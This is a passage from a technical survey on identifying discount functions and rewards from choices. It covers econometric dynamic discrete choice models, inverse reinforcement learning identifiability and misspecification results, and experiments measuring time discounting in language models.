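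Norets and Tang also found that choice data can determine predictions more precisely than the parameters behind them. They simulated choices from Rust's bus model and treated the discount factor as known. Without an assumed distribution, the choices were compatible with running-cost parameters five times their true values. Yet when they changed how quickly buses accumulate miles, the range of predicted replacement rates was small compared with sampling error for most mileages. A company planning new bus routes might therefore get a useful forecast from a model whose estimated costs were badly wrong.

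### Separating present bias from long-run discounting

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting has two parameters, β and δ, and without further assumptions every pair of values fits the same choice probabilities. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove this for people who foresee their own changes of mind, and show how two exclusion restrictions can help identify the parameters.

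A person who faces a decision three times has no future to discount in the last period. In the second period, the person gives the last period a weight of βδ. A variable that affects only the last period therefore identifies βδ, but no amount of second-period data can separate β from δ. In the first period, the person gives the second period a weight of βδ and the last a weight of βδ². A second exclusion restriction, on first-period utility, can then separate the two parameters.

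With more periods, the two equations can have several solutions. If the decision comes up ten times and the exclusion restrictions apply to the fourth and fifth periods, Abbring and colleagues put the maximum at 30 pairs of β and δ, though usually far fewer pairs solve the equations.

In practice, β and δ are hard to estimate separately because quite different pairs of values predict similar behaviour. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, the weights on the next two periods are 0.72 and 0.648, and with β = 0.75 and δ = 0.96, they are 0.72 and 0.691. In simulations of the three-period model, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product βδ precisely, but not β or δ separately. They attribute this to exclusion restrictions that don't capture preference reversals well.

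Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, obtains a single pair from changes in choices over time, again for people who foresee their changes of mind. The method requires stronger restrictions on utility.

In *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023) use decisions with an option that ends the problem, such as dropping out of school or installing solar panels. If present utilities stay the same over time, four consecutive periods are enough to recover the discounting of people who foresee their changes of mind, even if the observer never sees the final period. For people who don't foresee them, the observer needs the last three periods. These people mispredict their own behaviour, so the observer can't infer their expectations from their later choices.

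Wang and colleagues contrast this with a negative result by Paul Heidhues and Philipp Strack on when people complete a task. An observer who doesn't know how the inconvenience of the task varies from day to day can't identify time preferences from completion times alone. Someone who puts off a tax return until the deadline may be present-biased, or may have been waiting for a free afternoon.

### The dispute over mammography

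*Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2010; journal version 2015) was an early application to present bias. It examined women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram, which is unpleasant now but may protect their health later. Norets and Tang explain that the medical history of a woman's parents can serve as the excluded variable, because it affects her chance of developing breast cancer but probably not how unpleasant she finds the test. Fang and Wang reported evidence of both present bias and naivety, a failure to foresee one's own future present bias.

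Fang and Wang also offered a proof that the model is "generically" identified, which normally means identified except in rare special cases. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that Fang and Wang's definition is too weak to have this meaning. They gave two examples that satisfy it, one with parameters that are identified everywhere and one with parameters that are identified nowhere. They also found the proof incorrect and incomplete.

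The criticism invalidates the proof, but the estimates could still be right. Abbring and colleagues later wrote that their results suggest the model may be identified. But those results cover only people who foresee their present bias, so they can't support the separate finding of naivety. The exclusion restriction also needs a separate defence, because a woman whose mother had breast cancer may find a mammogram more frightening, or more reassuring, than other women do.

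### When history matters

In the standard model, the order of past decisions does not matter once the observer knows the present state. Schiraldi and Levy (2020), in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that an observer can identify the discount factor if present utility or the available options depend on the past, as long as the dependence reaches back at least two periods.

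Suppose a supplier won't sell a new machine to anyone who bought one two periods earlier. Two managers have identical good machines today, and both are free to buy. One bought a machine last period and so can't buy next period, while the other can. Their present utilities and options are the same, so a difference in their behaviour today shows how much they care about next period. If the rule applied only to purchases made one period earlier, last period's purchase would restrict today's options and have no separate effect on tomorrow's.

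This has an advantage over an ordinary exclusion restriction because the observer can often see which options are available instead of having to assume it. Schiraldi and Levy can also recover the utility of every option, whereas most other methods set the utility of one option to zero. Norets and Tang show that setting it to zero generally gives wrong forecasts of how people will respond to new transition probabilities if the true utility of that option varies between states.

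To recover quasi-hyperbolic discounting from people's choices, researchers need to observe people who can commit permanently to an option starting now, and can also commit today to an option that takes effect several periods later. The immediate commitment involves the short-run penalty β, and the delayed one makes it possible to separate β from long-run discounting. Schiraldi and Levy point out that field experiments usually offer only one commitment contract on one occasion, which isn't enough.

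### Bed nets in Odisha

Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, applied these ideas to insecticide-treated bed nets in rural Odisha, India. The nets protect against malaria but need regular re-treatment. Households strongly believed the nets were effective and could buy them through a micro-credit scheme, yet nearly half didn't.

For the excluded variable, Mahajan and colleagues used households' beliefs about the future, collected in a survey. Two households in the same circumstances should get the same present utility from a purchase even if one expects more malaria. If the household that expects more malaria isn't much more likely to buy a net, it must give the future little weight. Mahajan and colleagues also used answers to survey questions about time preference as imperfect signals of whether each household was time-consistent.

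| Type of household | Approximate share | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | One-third | 1 by definition |
| Present-biased and unaware of it | One-half | 0.06 |
| Present-biased and aware of it | One-sixth | 0.16 |

The time-consistent households hardly discounted the future. The estimates for the others are extreme, since a β of 0.06 means a household would want at least 17 units of utility later to give up one now. Without further assumptions, the paper's theorem gives only a range for the discounting of unaware households. The figures in the table come from a version of the model with a specific formula for utility.

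Errors in the reported beliefs could also account for part of the apparent present bias. If a household's survey answers are only a rough guide to the beliefs it acts on, its purchases will be only weakly related to those answers, which may make the household look less concerned about the future than it is. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen households accurate information about local malaria risk. Households that ignored the future wouldn't change their purchases, even if a second survey showed that they believed the information.

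Mahajan and colleagues also offered a contract that bundled a net with two later re-treatments. The unaware households bought it more often, although in theory it should have appealed to households that knew they might not re-treat their nets. Abbring and colleagues suggest that willingness to restrict one's own future choices may be better evidence of present bias than exclusion restrictions are. But a household that fully expects to re-treat its net has no reason to avoid paying in advance, so buying this bundle doesn't show that the household foresees a change of mind. Charging slightly more for the bundle than for separate re-treatments would be a better test, because a household sure of its future behaviour would then have a reason to refuse.

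## Inferring rewards and discounting from the policies of learning agents

Economists who study repeated decisions often fix the discount factor in advance and infer utilities from the choices. Similarly, in inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually assumes that an agent discounts exponentially with a known δ, then uses the agent's policy to infer the reward function, which gives the reward for each action in each state.

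Some researchers infer an agent's reward function to imitate the agent. If a robot only has to drive like a skilled human driver, any reward function that reproduces the driving will do. Others want to know what the agent values, so that they can predict its behaviour or act on its behalf in new situations. It matters a great deal to them whether other reward functions would fit the same policy.

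In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from an optimal control rule. For example, a heating system might minimise a weighted sum of the squared temperature error and the squared heating effort, and Kalman's question is whether an observer could work out the weights from the system's behaviour.

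In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal when there are finitely many states and the reward depends only on the state. There are always many such functions. For instance, if every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal. They therefore chose the reward function under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but nothing in the behaviour favours it over the other reward functions that fit.

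### Any value function gives a fitting reward

An agent that always takes the best action reveals little about how much better that action is. Cao and colleagues therefore study agents that choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. Their choice probabilities follow the same logit formula as the machine manager's in the previous section. Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, and V(s) for the value of being in state s. On a suitable scale,

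ln π(a|s) = reward(s, a) + δ × average of V over next period's states − V(s)

Rearranging gives

reward(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − δ × average of V over next period's states

The observer can measure the probabilities of the actions and of the next states, and assumes δ, but doesn't know V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function V the observer picks, this formula gives a reward function that would produce exactly the observed policy, with V as its values.

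The manager from the previous section kept good machines 90% of the time and worn ones 50% of the time. Each period, a good machine had a 50% chance of wearing out. We must infer four rewards, one for each action in each state, from only two independent choice probabilities. The table shows three reward functions that fit this behaviour exactly when δ is 0.9. The last column gives the share of worn machines that the same manager would replace if new machines had only a 25% chance of wearing out.

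| Value of a good machine minus value of a worn one | Keep good | Replace good | Keep worn | Replace worn | Worn machines replaced if machines last longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 50% |
| 10 | 5.4 | −1.3 | −0.7 | −9.7 | 88% |
| −10 | −5.6 | −3.3 | −0.7 | 8.3 | 2% |

The manager in the second row profits from good machines but finds replacing worn ones expensive, while the manager in the third row dislikes running good machines and enjoys replacing worn ones. They behave identically until the machines change. Economists avoid this ambiguity by setting the reward for replacement to zero in both states, which amounts to choosing a value difference of 1.6 and gives a prediction of 59%.

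The case in the first row is also common in practice. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly treat V as constant, and so assume that the agent ignores the future.

Knowing more about the reward can narrow the possibilities. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which the policy determines the reward up to a constant, if the reward depends only on the state. The machine data are inconsistent with a reward of this kind. The manager replaces half of all worn machines. If the reward were the same whether or not the manager replaced a machine, good and worn machines would have to be equally valuable to the manager, who would then also replace half of all good machines. The manager replaces 10% of them.

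Even where the assumption of state-only rewards holds, it isn't enough to identify δ. The future then affects choices only through the product δV, so halving δ and doubling V leaves every choice the same. A different state-only reward fits the new values.

### One reward under two discount factors

Cao and colleagues show that an observer can usually recover the reward function, up to an added constant, by watching two agents that pursue the same reward with different, known discount factors. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any choice.

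Suppose a second manager has the same machines and rewards as the first, but a δ of 0.5. The observer sees this manager replace 7.3% of good machines and 33.5% of worn ones. Let x be the extra value of a good machine to the first manager and y its extra value to the second.

Replacing a machine leads to a good one whatever its present state. The reward for replacing a good machine minus the reward for replacing a worn one is therefore ln(0.1/0.5) + x when calculated from the first manager's behaviour, and ln(0.073/0.335) + y when calculated from the second's. Both managers have the same rewards, so these two expressions must be equal.

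Replacing a good machine and keeping a worn one both leave the state unchanged. Comparing the rewards for these two actions gives a second equation:

ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.1x = ln(0.073/0.665) + 0.5y

The only solution is x = 1.61 and y = 1.52. With these values, the reward formula gives the same reward for replacement in both states, which economists would have had to assume.

The method fails if actions don't affect the next state, because agents with different discount factors then behave identically. Cao and colleagues give a general condition that rules out such cases. This condition always holds for a one-dimensional version of Kalman's problem with random noise, so two discount factors are enough in that case.

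They also tested the method on a simulated problem with ten states, five actions and randomly generated rewards. Given only the policy for δ = 0.95, their program reproduced the policy almost perfectly but found the wrong rewards. When they added the policy for δ = 0.25, it recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. However, they gave the program the exact policies, whereas a real observer has to estimate them.

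Estimation errors matter most when the discount factors are close together. In the machine example, solving for y requires dividing by their difference. A sampling error that shifts y by 0.1 when the factors are 0.9 and 0.5 would shift it by 4 if they were 0.9 and 0.89.

A researcher can give artificial agents the same reward and set their discount factors, but it's much harder to find two people who want exactly the same things and whose discount factors are already known. Cao and colleagues show that observing one agent in two sufficiently different environments also identifies the reward, as long as the agent's discount factor is known. The comparison between standard and durable machines in the previous section used the same kind of variation in environment to find δ.

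### Three kinds of non-exponential agent

If an agent doesn't discount exponentially, the observer also has to know how it deals with changes of mind. In the gym example from the first section, buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. If rewards t steps away are weighted by 1/(1 + t), the person initially plans to exercise, but would rather go home once they are a member.

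Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of agent by how they respond when non-exponential discounting changes their preferences over time. A resolute agent keeps using the discount weights it had at the start and exercises. A naïve agent wrongly expects to exercise and buys a gym membership it never uses. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not use the membership and goes straight home. With exponential discounting, all three would behave the same way.

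The next table applies the logit formula to each kind of agent. The values are relative to going home and are calculated assuming that the agent makes no random errors later.

| Kind of agent | Value of buying | Chance of buying | Value of exercising once a member | Chance of exercising once a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% |
| Naïve | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| Sophisticated | −1 | 27% | −1 | 27% |

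The resolute agent values exercising at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, because it still counts time from the start.

An observer can use these probabilities to tell the three agents apart if the rewards are known, but not otherwise. For example, a sophisticated agent that gets a reward of 1 instead of −1 from buying a membership also buys 73% of the time and exercises 27% of the time. An observer who doesn't know the rewards therefore can't tell whether the person mistakenly expects to exercise or simply likes being a member.

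Acting differently in the same state at different times can identify an agent as resolute. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent chooses between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later. If it starts at this choice, it takes the 2, because the delay discounts the 3 to 1.5. If it starts two steps earlier, the rewards are worth 2/3 and 3/4 at that point, so a resolute agent plans to take the 3 and keeps to that plan. Naïve and sophisticated agents take the 2 in both cases.

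Sophisticated agents raise a further problem because the same rewards and weights can lead to more than one policy. An agent may know that it will later be indifferent between two options, but care now which one it will take. Its present choice depends on how it expects to break the tie. Skalse and Abate get a single policy by assuming that the agent takes tied options equally often.

### Rewards that fit but give the wrong advice

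Suppose a program infers the gym-goer's rewards from their behaviour in order to help them. It might treat their steep discounting as a mistake and look for the best plan with δ = 0.9. With the true rewards, this plan is to buy the membership and exercise, which is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9.

Suppose that buying the membership brings an extra reward of 12, followed one step later by a loss of 24, whether the member exercises or goes home. The weight on the next step is 1/2, so the gain and loss cancel at the time of purchase. The loss doesn't affect the member's next choice, because it is the same for both options. All three kinds of agent would therefore behave as before, and the program can't distinguish these rewards from the true ones. But with δ = 0.9, the extra gain and loss add up to 12 − 21.6 = −9.6, which lowers the plan's value to −0.7, and the program would recommend going straight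 home.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is almost universal. Their Theorem 9 applies to any other discount function that weights a gain one step away differently from the agent's. Whatever the true reward function is, a second reward function produces the same behaviour in the agent but different behaviour under the other discount function. If that discount function is exponential, even the best policy can differ. The proof constructs the second reward function by adding a gain for entering some state and a loss for leaving it, as in the gym example.

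Theorem 8 covers discount functions that agree at one step but differ later. For instance, the exponential function with δ = 0.8 and the hyperbola with k = 0.25 from the first section give the same weight to a reward one step away, but weights of 0.64 and 0.667 to a reward two steps away. Adding 10 to an immediate reward and 15 to its alternative two steps away doesn't change the hyperbolic agent's choice, because it values the delayed 15 at 10. The exponential agent values it at only 9.6, so the same change favours the immediate reward. Theorem 8 guarantees only that some environment with this problem exists, whereas Theorem 9 applies to nearly every environment that meets its conditions.

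Both theorems assume that the agent's task has finitely many states and actions and ends within a fixed number of steps, and that the agent's choices follow a logit rule. Theorem 9 also requires that the agent's actions affect its chance of reaching at least one state before the end. The observer has unlimited data but no prior knowledge of the rewards. The assumption of no prior knowledge matters most in practice, because someone who knows that gyms don't impose a large loss on members at their next visit can reject the altered rewards immediately.

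The theorems don't require hyperbolic discounting and apply equally to an exponential agent with δ = 0.5 and a helper that uses 0.9. The observer can still predict what the agent will do in the same environment, since every reward function that fits gives the same prediction there.

### When the assumed discount factor is wrong

So far the observer has known how the agent discounts. An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor may be unable to tell from the data. In the example with two managers, suppose the observer believes that the second manager's δ is 0.7, when it is really 0.5. The equations still have a solution that fits both managers' behaviour perfectly, but x is about 3.1 instead of 1.61. The observer would conclude that the reward for replacing a good machine is about 1.5 higher than the reward for replacing a worn one, when the two are actually equal.

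Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a framework for this kind of error. They call a method robust to a particular wrong assumption if it still finds a reward function equivalent to the true one. Two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same best policies or, in a stricter version, if they rank all policies in the same order.

In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error in the inferred reward using a distance between reward functions. This distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very slight errors in the assumed model of behaviour, which includes the discount factor, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

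To see why, suppose the person in the gym example discounts exponentially with δ = 0.9, and the observer assumes 0.89. A gain of 890 for buying a membership, followed by an unavoidable loss of 1,000 at the next step, cancels exactly under the observer's assumption, so the observer can't rule out this pair of rewards. At the true discount factor, the pair is worth 890 − 900 = −10, enough to turn a good plan worth 8.9 into a bad one. Larger gains and losses would cause larger errors, and their size can't be bounded from the behaviour.

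The wrong discount factor and the wrong rewards together reproduce the person's behaviour, so the error doesn't matter to someone who only wants to imitate that person in the same environment. But keeping the inferred rewards while changing the discount factor or the environment could lead to wrong predictions. Independent limits on what the rewards could be would reduce this risk.

### When the reward is known

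The reverse problem, inferring a discount function from known rewards, is easier. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) do this using the times at which an agent switches from one action to another. Both actions must be equally valuable at the moment of switching, so each switch gives an equation that the discount function has to satisfy.

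In one simulated task, an agent can spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it and receive interest for as long as the task lasts. The agent doesn't know the risk that the task will end, so its discount function has the form 1/(1 + t/m)ᵃ. It spends at first, but the longer the task lasts, the lower the risk appears, and eventually the agent starts to invest.

In a simpler version with a constant interest rate, agents with different values of a and m can switch to investing at the same time. After time t, an agent expects the task to last for another (m + t)/(a − 1). At 10% interest, investing is worthwhile once this expected remaining time reaches 10, so an agent with a = 2 and m = 5 switches at time 5, as does one with a = 3 and m = 15. Lowering the interest rate to 5% distinguishes them, because the first then switches at time 15 and the second at time 25.

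Schultheis and colleagues let the interest rate vary randomly and added noise to the switching times. Their method's best-fitting parameters were close to the true ones, both in this task and in another that involved moving along a line. They haven't yet applied the method to people. It requires both a formula for the discount function and an agent that behaves optimally.

The method also depends on which kind of agent the observer is watching. Schultheis and colleagues' agent carries out the plan that was best at the start, so it is resolute in Skalse and Abate's terms, although Schultheis and colleagues call its switch from spending to investing a preference reversal. A naïve agent with a = 2 and m = 5 would always plan to start investing five units of time later, but would never do so. A sophisticated agent with the same weights would never invest either. An observer who sees no switch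 at 10% interest and assumes that the agent is naïve or sophisticated can conclude only that m/(a − 1) is below 10.

### Separating goals from irrationality

Someone who buys a gym membership and doesn't use it may be naïve or may just like being a member. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this ambiguity is. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases, including how it discounts. If the planner can be anything, every reward function fits every policy, because some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

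One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. They give three examples that fit any policy:

- The agent has no preferences and just follows the policy.
- The agent cares only about the present step, and gets a reward of 1 for whatever the policy tells it to do.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever the policy tells it to do, and always chooses the worst option.

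The second agent has a discount factor of zero. Each explanation needs little more than a description of the policy itself, whereas a realistic account must also specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives an equally good explanation that is about as simple, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether a person likes or dislikes something. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, which depends on the programming language, and they acknowledge that their argument fails for some contrived languages.

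Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem. It does solve the one that Cao and colleagues studied, because they assume they know the planner.

Researchers have responded by restricting the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, together with the agent's preferences. Another group learned the planner from data, either by assuming it was close to noisily rational or by training on examples. A third approach treats biases as the best use of limited computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and note that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

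Each of these approaches adds an assumption that behaviour alone can't justify, so none refutes the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such assumptions are necessary. They suggest starting from the fact that people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

Under modest assumptions, a single choice can show that an agent does not care only about the present. If an observer knows that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, and knows a few of those rewards, they can draw this conclusion when the agent gives up a known reward now for a larger one later, because an agent that cared only about the present would never do so.

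### Measurements on language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) put the standard questions about delayed money to language models, which chose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after delays of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the amount that each model treated as equal to $1,000 now, and used 1,000 divided by this amount as the discount weight. A hyperbola fitted the weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o closely. Hyperbolas fitted larger models better than smaller ones, while exponential curves fitted larger models worse.

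As in experiments on people, these weights are correct only if utility is proportional to money. The paper also takes the hyperbolic shape as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape alone doesn't show this. A hyperbola with k = 1 per month gives a weight of 0.016 at 60 months, whereas an exponential with a monthly δ of 0.99 gives 0.55.

The hyperbola might be an average of many discount functions. If a model's answers imitate many people who discount exponentially at different rates, their average can look hyperbolic, as with the dopamine neurons. An experimenter could test this by asking for a series of choices in each conversation and fitting each series separately.

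*EconEvals* (2025) used a slightly different task, in which models chose on behalf of a user between 100 dollars now and another amount in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers calculated an implied interest rate only for models whose choices were sufficiently consistent. In separate trials, they told the models which interest rate to use, from 1% to 20%, to check whether the models could do the calculation.

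This check rules out poor arithmetic as an explanation, but a model that can apply a stated interest rate could more plausibly be applying a typical market rate when none is stated. Its answers would then reflect its estimate of interest rates rather than its own time discounting. Telling the model that the user can neither save nor borrow would help to separate these possibilities, though the answers might still reflect the preferences it attributes to the user.

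Other models don't answer consistently enough to have a meaningful discount rate. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. A better return for waiting should make the later payment more attractive, but most models' fitted choices didn't follow this pattern, including those of several models that reason before answering.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a 27-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure the discount rate k. The models' values were below 0.005 per day, between a third and an eighth of the human value of about 0.013. A reward loses half its value in 77 days at k = 0.013 and in 200 days at k = 0.005. Reasoning before answering made a small model more impatient and a model about twice its size more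 patient, so k depended on how the researchers ran the test.

They also gave 30 models a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and at least 100,000 dollars in ten years. In some versions the money had to arrive by a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller payment could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the ten-year payment about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered correctly at least 95% of the time.

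Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B's preference stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the options. An observer who saw only those answers might have concluded that the model had a stable discount function, and wrongly expected it to take deadlines into account.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then added a particular pattern to the model's internal activity at one layer, which multiplied the odds of it choosing a long-term option over a short-term one by about 3.4. In open-ended answers, the same kind of change shifted the model from dealing with urgent problems towards long-term strategy. The pattern may affect how the model weights delayed rewards, or it may just make the model favour anything that sounds long-term. Testing the altered model on payments at many delays, all described in the same neutral words, would help to distinguish these explanations.
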